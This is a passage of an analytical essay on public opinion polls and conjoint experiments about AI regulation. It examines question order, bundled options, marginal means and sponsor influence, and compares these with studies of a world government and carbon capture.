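| Want guardrails, but prefer no data centre to an unregulated one | 19 | Ban | Guardrails |
| Would rather have either kind of data centre than none | 21 | No rules | Guardrails |
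| Can decide only if guardrails are on offer | 7 | Not sure | Guardrails |
| Undecided in both cases | 15 | Not sure | Not sure |

The institute published totals for each question, not individual sequences of answers, so other electorates would also fit these totals. In this one, the 57 per cent who chose the ban include 19 people who only wanted to avoid something worse. If all 100 people could choose among the three policies, and the six who prefer no rules to guardrails came from the third group, 41 would choose guardrails, 38 the ban and six no rules, leaving the ban far short of a majority but only three votes behind guardrails.

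The order of the questions may have caused some of the drop. In the published questionnaire, the choice between a ban and guardrails comes last, just after the choice between guardrails and no rules. If everyone answered in that order, some may have picked guardrails again to be consistent. Giving each pair to a different random third of the sample would rule this out.

The regulated option also combines several measures, which could include safety and security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. We can't tell from the poll which of these won people over. None of them deals with the electricity or water that a data centre uses, so people who object on those grounds had no reason to switch. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* also overstates the result by announcing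 majority support for a regulated data centre. The regulated option had a majority when the alternative was an unregulated data centre, but 47 per cent when the alternative was the ban.

The survey's questions on advanced AI show an even larger swing. One option, which the institute labelled a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Support for the ban was therefore 42 points lower when the alternative was standards. Respondents also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78 to 8, so the three results give a consistent order, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The RAND survey couldn't produce such an order, because its respondents named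 only their favourite.

This order is more useful to a legislator than any single percentage. It implies that most voters want rules, and that many would accept a ban if they couldn't have them. Opponents of all regulation who block moderate standards might therefore increase support for a ban.

Voters also preferred a mandatory government review of advanced models before release to a voluntary one, by 65 to 22 per cent. So far the government's approach has been closer to the voluntary option. President Trump's order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). In September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

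### Why a pause wins in one poll and loses in another

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that the institute commissioned in autumn 2025. The polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults, whom it describes as randomly selected. Of these, 64 per cent said that developers should build superhuman AI only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never. On a separate question, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Slow, heavily regulated development had the support of 73 per cent, with 12 per cent opposed. These findings seem to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 21 per cent favoured a ban.

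The first of these results combines two positions, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. 30 per cent would never allow superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it once it is confirmed that people can control it and make it safe. Someone in the second group might be content with a strict licensing system, which would also keep a potentially dangerous model off the market until its makers had shown it was safe.

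The pause and the AI Policy Institute's ban are very similar, since both would stop development until someone proves it is safe. They differ mainly in the other options respondents could choose.

| Proposal | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | None; respondents rated it separately | 64% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
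| The same ban (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory standards | 21% |

The pause got about as much support with no stated alternative as the ban got against no regulation. Perhaps people who rate a pause without seeing an alternative compare it with what they think is happening now. About half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. If they compared the pause with that, the 64 per cent who supported it probably included many who would have preferred strong rules to a pause.

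Many respondents did not treat the policies as alternatives. The institute found that 73 per cent supported slow development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both. A government can't do both at once. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

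Other differences between the polls make the comparison rough. The AI Policy Institute asked only likely voters, eight months later, and its ban would apply even to the next model slightly better than the current ones. Its respondents were much more willing to delay AI smarter than humans, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48 per cent agreed with that statement and also chose standards over the ban. Their answers are consistent if they expected the standards to require such a demonstration.

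### Regulation "like pharmaceuticals"

Pollsters often describe a hypothetical institution by comparing it with a real one. The AI Policy Institute mentioned a safety review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", and the Future of Life Institute asked about regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Such comparisons convey a lot in a few words because most people know that a company can't sell a new drug until a government agency has approved it, and that testing takes years.

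But comparing a proposed AI regime to an existing regulator also brings in opinions about that regulator. Someone who thinks that drug regulators keep useful treatments from patients may reject a similar system for AI, and someone who trusts them may support it without asking how anyone would test an AI model. Drug testers can look for a specific effect on a specific disease, while a general AI model has many uses, and respondents may not notice this difference.

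Support for review doesn't seem to have depended on the drug comparison in the AI Policy Institute's poll. *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the full wording, shows that required review beat voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent without the comparison. When the introduction mentioned new drugs, a formal safety review beat "light-touch oversight" by 68 to 20. This isn't a clean test, because the alternatives differed and the introduction also warned of red tape.

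The Future of Life Institute's results are harder to interpret. Support for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was about as high as for slow, heavily regulated development, and regulation "like software" was the third most popular approach. Among men, tech workers and people who use AI every day, the software approach was the most popular. American companies can usually sell software without asking a regulator, so regulating AI like software would be very different from regulating it like pharmaceuticals. People could support both because they rated each separately. Some may have responded to the word "regulation" and paid little attention to what came after it.

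A pollster could measure how a comparison affects support by describing an agency with the same powers, budget and delays to three random groups. The pollster would tell one group that the agency resembles a drug regulator, tell another that it resembles an aviation regulator, and give the third no comparison. Any difference in support would then come from the comparison.

### Sponsors with a cause

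Both institutes campaign on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and had more than 800 signatures at its launch. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that the institute released the poll alongside the statement. The prohibition would last until there is a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", so a poll that finds little buy-in directly helps the campaign. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, which covers an earlier poll, notes that the AI Policy Institute says it believes "proactive government regulation" can significantly reduce AI's destabilising effects.

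A sponsor's aims are a good reason to read its poll questions, though they don't make its figures wrong. The Future of Life Institute says that only 5 per cent support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those people chose an answer saying that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Another answer, which allowed development through normal business processes, is arguably nearer to the status quo. Together, the two answers drew 17 per cent for AI that matches human experts and 16 per cent for superhuman AI, which is still a small minority but about three times the 5 per cent that the institute reports.

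Respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI. It listed abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and improving itself, and mentioned that many researchers expect such AI to follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. It included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Many people would have been guessing without some explanation, but this one made loss of control easy to imagine.

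Some answers suggest that people found the questions hard. For example, 23 per cent said the potential extinction of humanity was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. They may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but some were probably confused by the combination of "bad" and "not".

The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but the questions offering a choice between standards, a ban and no regulation did not. Respondents read that the standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, but read nothing about their costs. If the questions came in the published order, respondents had probably also just agreed or disagreed with statements about losing control of AI. Support was sometimes lower when the institute included opposing arguments. After reading that government testing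 might slow American AI development, 59 per cent supported the testing and 23 per cent opposed it. After a similar warning, 71 per cent supported the bill to require safety tests before release and 13 per cent opposed it. Omitting the opposing arguments may therefore have inflated the 78 to 8 result, but is unlikely to have created the majority.

Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI point in the same direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults in early 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Fox News poll drew its sample at random from a national voter file, whereas the AI Policy Institute polled people who had signed up for online panels. Neither the Annenberg nor the Fox News poll included a ban or a pause, so they can't show how many people want one.

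### Hearing both sides first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what people want after they have considered the arguments. Its respondents read a short briefing on each proposal, judge how convincing they find the arguments for and against, and then give their view. Experts from each side check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025.

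Most of the proposals concerned AI that makes important decisions about people, for example on jobs, loans or medical care. Of the respondents, 79 per cent supported requiring such programs to pass a government test before use, 78 per cent supported allowing the government to audit programs already in use, and 74 per cent supported making companies disclose, if asked, how they had trained their programs. In the previous survey, in March 2024, the figures were 81, 77 and 72 per cent.

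Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 per cent found each argument in favour convincing. At least 59 + 77 − 100 = 36 per cent must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, and many of them still supported the tests. Their support is therefore better evidence of a considered preference than an answer to a single sentence would be. However, the survey didn't record what respondents thought before the briefing, so we can't tell how many changed their minds. The totals have been steady since 2024, but individuals may still have changed their views, as Converse's voters did.

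The survey also covered a hypothetical treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets without human control, and a new international agency to enforce it. Respondents read that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. Afterwards 74 per cent supported the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Support was 75 per cent among Republicans and 77 per cent among Democrats.

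The agency and the ban were presented as one proposal, so the 74 per cent may include people who wanted the weapons banned but gave little thought to who would enforce the ban. Respondents also judged each proposal separately, so they could support both a government test before release and an audit afterwards without saying which they would keep if there were money for only one.

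## Experiments that vary one feature of a regime at a time

A conjoint experiment could have shown whether the Americans who supported a ban on autonomous weapons in the University of Maryland's survey also wanted the agency that would enforce it. In such an experiment, researchers describe each regime as a short list of features, vary the features at random and ask people which of two regimes they prefer. With enough choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a regime's appeal, which avoids the problem of bundling.

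Companies use the method to learn, for example, whether buyers care more about a phone's battery or its camera. Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto worked out its statistical basis for political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) and applied it to choices between election candidates and to attitudes towards immigrants. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual terms: each option is a profile, its features are attributes, and an attribute's possible values are levels. In a forced-choice design, respondents must pick one profile even if they like none of them.

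Suppose half the proposals in an experiment are for international rules and half for national ones. A computer sets the other features at random, so the international proposals are no more likely than the national ones to promise safety or put governments in charge. If people choose the international proposals more often, they must be responding to the word "international", or to something it suggests to them.

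### Eight regimes in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren of the University of Gothenburg and Jonas Tallberg of Stockholm University carried out such an experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026. In December 2025, the polling company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Every proposal for regulating AI had three features, each with two levels:

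- Purpose: to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Who develops the rules: government authorities or technology firms.
- Where the rules apply: at the national or the international level.

These make eight possible regimes. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. In each pair they picked the proposal they preferred, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three, they read a short text on the possible benefits and risks of AI in that area. The one on policing mentioned efficiency and security as benefits, and bias, over-policing and violations of privacy as risks.

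Lundgren and Tallberg chose hypothetical proposals so that they could vary the features more precisely and respondents would not be thinking of a real one. A question about the EU's AI Act would partly have measured what people think of the EU, and the Act has only one combination of features. The researchers used only three features to keep the comparison manageable.

### How often safety wins

The results are reported as marginal means. A level's marginal mean is how often people chose proposals with that level, averaged over everything else that varied. If a level made no difference overall, its marginal mean would be 50 per cent, because people chose one proposal from each pair.

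People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. These figures understate how often safety beat innovation when the two were paired, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose and people had to reject one of them.

With fully independent features, the purposes would match in half the pairs, and in those pairs each purpose's average is 50 per cent by definition. If w is the share of wins for safety when the purposes differ, then:

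0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × w = 0.5625, so w = 0.625

However, the survey platform never showed two identical proposals. Any of seven other regimes could appear beside a given proposal, and only three of those seven share its purpose. The purposes therefore matched in 3/7 of the pairs, or about 43 per cent, and the calculation becomes:

3/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × w = 0.5625, so w ≈ 0.61

When one proposal promised safety and the other promised innovation, people picked the safety proposal about 61 times in 100. When they picked the innovation proposal, it was sometimes because they preferred its other features.

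The other two gaps were about a quarter as large. Rules from governments beat rules from companies by 2.9 points, and international rules beat national ones by the same amount. By the same calculation, the preferred option won only about 52.5 times in 100 when the proposals differed on that feature. People chose the proposal on the left 55.8 per cent of the time, so position affected choices more than who made the rules or whether they were national or international. This can't bias the averages, since every option appeared equally often on both sides.

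Inattention doesn't explain the results. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only radio and TikTok. When Lundgren and Tallberg left these people out, the preferences became slightly stronger.

The preference for government grew during the interview. The gap was 4.0 points larger in the second set of comparisons than in the first, and 2.9 points larger in the third. Since the average over all three was 2.9, the gap in the first set must have been only about half a point. People may have worked out what they thought of self-regulation during the interview, or they may have grown tired and adopted a simple rule. The preference for safety showed no reliable change, so it seems more likely that people already held it before the interview. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions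 through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered a trial that could help show how much such exercises change people's views. Respondents say how important they consider three policy objectives, both before and after they face trade-offs in AI traffic management, while a control group reads only a neutral description.

When people rated the proposals, even the less preferred features scored above the midpoint of 4. The published estimates imply an average of about 4.5 for the least popular regime, in which companies write national rules to promote innovation, and 4.8 for the most popular, in which governments agree international rules for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that support for regulation doesn't depend on a particular design. That is plausible, because respondents separately agreed that AI requires regulation, with an average of 5.3 out of 7. But the difference of a third of a point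 between the most and least popular regimes also suggests many people would not mind much which one they got.

### Differences between countries and groups

The table gives the gap in percentage points for each country. A minus sign means people leaned towards innovation, companies or national rules. An asterisk marks a gap too uncertain to distinguish from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
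|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries put safety first. That claim is too strong for China and India, where the gap in favour of safety is statistically significant only without the survey weights. Chinese respondents cared much more about having government in charge, and they preferred national regulation. Americans had no clear preference about the level of regulation, although a multinational partnership was among the most popular operators in Sargent and colleagues' survey. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by companies.

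The overall average counts each country about equally, although nearly four fifths of the seven countries' people live in China or India. Weighting the countries by population would lower the safety gap and raise the government gap, bringing both to roughly 5 points. Safety was therefore the most important feature in the average country, but it may not have been for the average person. The population-weighted result is itself uncertain, because online panels reach few Indians with little education, and the survey had to give some of them about 17 times the normal weight.

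Respondents distinguished between uses of AI. They had no clear preference between governments and companies for the workplace, but favoured governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. The preference for international rules was 5.0 points for warfare and about 2 for the other uses. This makes sense because an employer can follow national rules without knowing what foreign employers do, but an army may be reluctant to restrain itself unless its enemies do too.

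The survey also tested how far general attitudes explain the preference for international rules. The preference was sizable among people who would give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems, and nearly absent among those who would not. Confidence in the United Nations made only a modest difference. So people seem to have judged "international" mainly by their attitude to cooperation between countries, and less by their opinion of the UN.

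Elite respondents, those with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, had a safety gap 8.5 points smaller than people with none of these characteristics. Their government gap was 8.6 points larger, and the two groups did not differ clearly on level. Differences between countries may explain some of this. By the study's definitions, 48 per cent of Indian and 35 per cent of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13 per cent in Britain, Germany and the United States. An elite drawn from all seven samples would therefore contain many people from the two countries whose respondents cared least about safety. Comparing elites with others within each country would settle this.

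### An average is not a majority

A marginal mean above 50 per cent does not necessarily mean that most people prefer a feature. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that the usual average effect can indicate the opposite of what most people prefer, even if every respondent chooses rationally, because it combines how many people want a feature with how much they care about it.

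Suppose regimes differ only in purpose and level. Of 100 people, 60 prefer international rules but care more about purpose, so level decides their choice only when the purposes match. The other 40 care only about having national rules. Consider the pairs in which one proposal is international and the other national:

- In half of these pairs the purposes match, and the 60 all choose the international proposal.
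- In the other half the purposes differ, and the 60 choose by purpose. The purpose they want is on the international side half the time.
- The 60 therefore choose the international proposal in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent of the pairs, and the 40 never do.

The international proposal wins 0.6 × 75 = 45 per cent of the time. A newspaper might report that people prefer national rules, although 60 of the 100 would choose international ones if the proposals were otherwise the same.

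A gap near zero is just as ambiguous. The American result on level could come from a public that doesn't care about level, or from two large camps with strong opposing preferences. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) distinguishes using the method to find out people's preferences from using it to estimate how a feature changes an option's chances of selection, which requires a different quantity. A party choosing a manifesto might need the estimate, because strong feelings can move votes. A government that wants to know how many citizens favour an international regime needs the preferences themselves, and could get closer to them by showing everyone some pairs of regimes that differ only in level.

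### What three features leave out

Marginal means are useful for comparing features because the features varied separately. Someone who wanted safety under a national agency could choose that combination, which was impossible in the British scenarios. Lundgren and Tallberg also checked whether people valued features more in combination, such as safety rules when governments wrote them. They found at most a small effect, so on average people seem to have valued each of the three features about the same regardless of the other two.

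The drawback is that each proposal consisted of three short phrases. It didn't describe how the regime would come about or what a day would be like when it worked or failed. "International" meant rules "agreed internationally by many countries", without specifying which countries or who would enforce them. An inspectorate, a treaty banning large models and a joint laboratory could all count as safety-oriented, governmental and international. The researchers place both the EU's AI Act, a law with fines, and the OECD's AI principles, a recommendation, in that category.

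The purpose labels were not quite equal either. One mentioned people and the harms they would avoid, while the other didn't mention who would benefit from innovation. The researchers anticipated that innovation might seem more abstract, so they put concrete benefits in the introductory texts. But respondents never learned what either purpose would cost. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo's study of six countries in 2024, found that in most policy areas, arguments about the costs of regulation lowered support by more than arguments about AI's risks or non-government alternatives changed it. The preference for safety might therefore be weaker if respondents were told the costs of each proposal.

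Another difficulty is that people normally infer one feature from another. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) argues that conjoint experiments measure a feature's effect with the other listed features held fixed, but that its total effect, including such inferences, may be what matters. Suppose a campaigner says only that AI regulation should be international. If 80 per cent of listeners assume that international rules would aim at safety, and only 50 per cent assume this of national rules, the inference adds 0.3 × 12.5 = 3.75 points to the word's own effect of 2.9, for a total of about 6.7. The paper proposes one extra experiment to measure such inferences, and tries it in a study about election candidates. For AI, researchers could tell people only a regime's level, such as national or international, and ask what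 purpose they would expect it to have.

Researchers can also put more of the institution into the list. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. Their proposals for an international agreement on AI varied in four ways:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
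| Participating countries | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the writing | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Focus | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general |

People preferred agreements with many members, UN leadership and some form of enforcement. This makes it less likely that people support "international" regulation only because the word sounds pleasant, since respondents still favoured broad agreements that somebody would enforce. The Helsinki experts, by contrast, ranked the UN last among forums for cooperation, but they compared it with technical standards bodies and safety institutes, while the public compared it with individual powers and blocs. Li found that Americans and Chinese trust the rival government least, so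 the public may have preferred the UN partly because it is not a rival power.

When Gallego and colleagues asked directly about AI's risks, people most often named autonomous weapons and job displacement as their main worries. In the conjoint experiment, however, they most favoured agreements on user data. The researchers suggest that people may expect governance to work better for user data. If so, the choices mix what people want with what they think is feasible, even though the experiment separated the features.

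A possible middle way is to turn the random features back into stories. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes a platform on which a language model writes up each combination as a short scenario, or an image model draws it. The first trial showed 55 participants pictures of care robots. In scenarios about regimes, the inspector and the hospital could stay the same in every version while the treaty's membership changed. However, the language model may also change things nobody asked it to. If it describes every international regime as calm and every national one as hurried, the features are bundled again. Researchers would need to check the texts for such patterns before showing them to anyone.

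### Do governments ignore what people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg sort real regimes by the same three features and conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". The EU comes closest to the most popular combination. The American approach, which they describe as combining innovation, self-regulation and national rules, matches the least popular one. China's approach matches the average preference for government authority but differs from public preferences in its level and partly in its purpose.

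The American case is the most convincing. The estimates for US respondents imply that they would choose a regime like their country's about 40 per cent of the time, and the most popular combination about 60 per cent. The regime's purpose accounts for nearly 17 points of that 20-point difference. Putting government in charge adds less than 3, and making the rules international adds almost nothing. This supports the claim that many Americans want their country's policy to give more weight to safety, but gives little support to the idea that they object to its being national.

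Other American surveys have similar findings on the purpose of regulation. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead in AI. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which most registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In the same poll, 51 per cent said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for the issue and 54 per cent said this of the tech industry, so some people must have wanted both. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could not choose shared responsibility, which may partly explain why the gap on who regulates was so small. Distrust of both sides may be another reason. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, reports that the public supports AI governance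 but has only low to middling trust in the institutions that might provide it.

For China, the claim depends on whose preferences count. China's national approach differs from the average preference across seven countries, but Chinese respondents themselves preferred national regulation. They chose safety over innovation by only 1.3 points, so a national, government-run regime that promotes innovation is close to the top of their ranking and would come above the most popular regime worldwide. An experiment about using AI in war, though not about who should regulate it, also suggests that Chinese opinion differs. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in China, Brazil, Germany and the United States reacted similarly to information about targeting risks, but that overall support for using such weapons was higher in China.

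The EU's good result should be read with more caution, because Germany was the only EU country in the sample. Policy has also been changing. In the University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025), researcher Sophie Morosoli argues that governments now tend to ease regulation, sometimes at the expense of citizens' rights. The AlgoSoc research programme asked citizens in several countries about this in April 2025 and concluded that they didn't want AI rules weakened.

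A regime that matches the three features may still be far from what people want. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States to judge 48 AI systems. The Act prohibits some of these systems, sets mandatory requirements for others and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. Participants thought that all 48 posed moderate risks and should be regulated, but they largely opposed bans. They seemed to want common minimum standards for every system, while the Act reserves strict duties for those it classes as high-risk. In an official consultation in 2020, 55 per cent of business respondents but only 39 per cent of citizens agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk systems.

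Lima and colleagues consider another reading, that laypeople may not distinguish well between the risks of different systems. If so, respondents who learned what each system does might accept the Act's categories. This objection applies less to Lundgren and Tallberg's results about a regime's purpose, because respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as much as everyone else did. But they preferred government to companies more strongly than other respondents did.

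Lundgren and Tallberg also expect regimes that match public preferences to be more politically durable, but their survey measured neither compliance nor votes. They cite a check of conjoint answers against real votes, but it concerned a different subject. They interviewed people only once, and they expect preferences to change as people experience AI. An accident could strengthen the demand for safety, while a medical breakthrough might make innovation look less abstract.

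## How preferences for unbuilt institutions and technologies hold up outside AI

The best way to check a preference for an AI regime would be to set up the regime and ask the same people again, or to hold a binding vote on it. Researchers have come closer to this on other subjects. They have varied the description of a world government, briefed people thoroughly on an unfamiliar technology, tracked opinion about a road toll from before it began until years later, and compared survey answers with real ballots. Each study applies at least one of the four tests of a considered preference: information, rewording, time and behaviour.

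### A world government in six versions

Nobody has lived under a world government, so people asked about one are in a similar position to people asked about an international AI authority. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries that together have 54 per cent of the world's population. Each person read one randomly assigned description. One group read only about "a world government". A second read that it would be democratic, with people everywhere represented through elections or other kinds of participation. A third read that it would have power over global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read both details. In the ten countries surveyed in 2021, two more groups read versions that gave the coronavirus pandemic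 as the example of a global issue.

| Version | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues, such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues, such as the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

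Either detail alone raised support by almost 20 points in the average country, but the two together raised it by only 21. If each had won over different people, support would have reached about 85 per cent (48 + 19 + 18). Either reassurance alone therefore seems to have been enough for most of those who changed sides. Ghassim and Pauli had suspected that the bare phrase makes people think of tyranny. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if any pleasant detail made people more favourable. A version with an irrelevant detail, such as the city where the government would meet, could have shown which explanation was right.

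The rise in support in the experiment doesn't mean that people failed the test of rewording, because a democratic government with limited powers is a different institution from one with no stated limits. A sensible person may want only the first. American opinion looks less consistent. The United States was the only country where a majority rejected every version. Opposition there ranged from 70 per cent for the bare idea to 55 per cent for the democratic and limited version. Yet Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global challenges. That is close to the same institution under a less alarming name, although the surveys also differed in other ways.

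The answer scale also affected how large the majorities looked. Respondents could choose three degrees of support or three of opposition, with no neutral answer. For the democratic and limited version, 42 per cent chose "somewhat support" or "somewhat oppose", and many of them might have preferred a midpoint. A survey in 101 countries commissioned by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders included a neutral category and found 40 per cent in favour of a world parliament, 27 per cent against and 33 per cent neutral. Supporters were therefore about 60 per cent of those who took a side, but well under half of all respondents. In Britain, where the polling company offered "don't know", 22 per cent of Ghassim and Pauli's respondents gave no opinion. In most of the other countries, where people could only skip the question, 1 per cent or fewer did so.

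These results carry over to AI fairly well, because respondents can't try out a world government or an AI agency before judging it. They suggest that a poll about "an international AI agency" with no details may underestimate support for a well-designed one. But the experiment gave only attractive details, and didn't tell respondents that a democratic world government could outvote or tax their own country. A real AI treaty would come with vetoes, costs and inspectors, so a poll that describes it only in flattering terms may overestimate support. American opinion also matters more for AI than the average of 17 countries, since many of the leading developers are in the United States.

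### Technologies that few people had heard of

Carbon capture and storage means collecting the carbon dioxide from burning coal or gas and burying it. In 2004 hardly anyone in the Netherlands knew about it. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), in *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture…*, compared the opinions people gave of six versions of the technology with and without a thorough briefing.

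The briefed group, 995 people, completed an Information-Choice Questionnaire, a method that Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s for decisions about electricity. It presents a decision as a problem to solve, here how to cut Dutch emissions by 20 per cent by 2030. Fourteen experts from ministries, research institutes, industry and an environmental group supplied the facts. Psychologists put them into plain language, and an independent committee checked that they were still accurate and balanced. Respondents read about 8 to 12 consequences of each technology and rated each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage). They then gave each of the six technologies a school grade from 1 to 10, where 6 is a bare pass, and chose one of them.

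A separate group of 327 people at first received only the names of the technologies. They said whether they had heard of each one and either graded it or answered "no opinion". About 12 minutes later, after a short introduction on the technologies' usefulness and two sentences about each, they graded them again.

| Technology | Never heard of it | Grade from the name alone | Grade after two sentences | Briefed group's grade |
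|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power stations | 68% | 5.72 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
| Fuel cells running on natural gas | 65% | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.51 |
| Hydrogen from coal | 82% | 5.83 | 6.37 | 6.27 |
| Hydrogen from natural gas, large plants | 71% | 6.23 | 6.50 | 6.35 |
| Methane from coal beds | 91% | 5.61 | 6.45 | 5.94 |
| Hydrogen from natural gas, for vehicles | 72% | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.46 |

Many of these answers were pseudo-opinions. For example, 183 of the 299 people who had never heard of extracting methane from coal beds graded it anyway. For most of the technologies, people's first and second grades correlated at about 0.35, so the first accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in the second (0.35² ≈ 0.12). De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call such grades "totally worthless" for predicting later ones.

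That is true of individuals, but the averages held up better, as they had for Converse's voters. People who knew only the names ranked the three gas technologies above the three coal ones, with methane from coal beds last, and the briefed group did the same. They may simply have reacted to the words "gas" and "coal".

A little information misled people more than none did. Two sentences moved coal-bed methane from last place to second, whereas the full briefing left it last. The briefed group had read, for example, that this technology might be usable for only 5 to 50 years and could raise energy prices by a third to 300 per cent. The comparison is between different people and the grades are close together, but the result is a warning for AI polls, which are usually just as brief.

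In a third group, 300 people did a tedious, irrelevant task between the two gradings instead of receiving information. Four of the six averages still changed, which the researchers attributed to bad mood. This is weaker evidence, because the largest change was only 0.16 of a grade and nobody measured their moods.

Even in the briefed group, people's grades did not always reflect how they had rated the facts. On average they rated accidents and deaths in coal mines at about −5, but a person's rating was unrelated to the grade they gave coal power stations. They may have thought the deaths were not a reason to reject the technology, or forgotten them by the time they graded it.

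The options offered also limit the result. All six technologies stored carbon underground, and 23 per cent of the briefed group said they felt restricted by this. Renewable energy, nuclear power and saving energy were not on the list. *Informed public opinions on CCS in comparison to other mitigation options* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues, 2009) describes a later questionnaire that gave 971 people a choice of seven ways to reduce emissions. In the first study, no more than 6.4 per cent found any one technology so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it, and the researchers concluded that widespread opposition was unlikely. That forecast covered the country as a whole, and people may feel differently about a storage site under their own neighbourhood.

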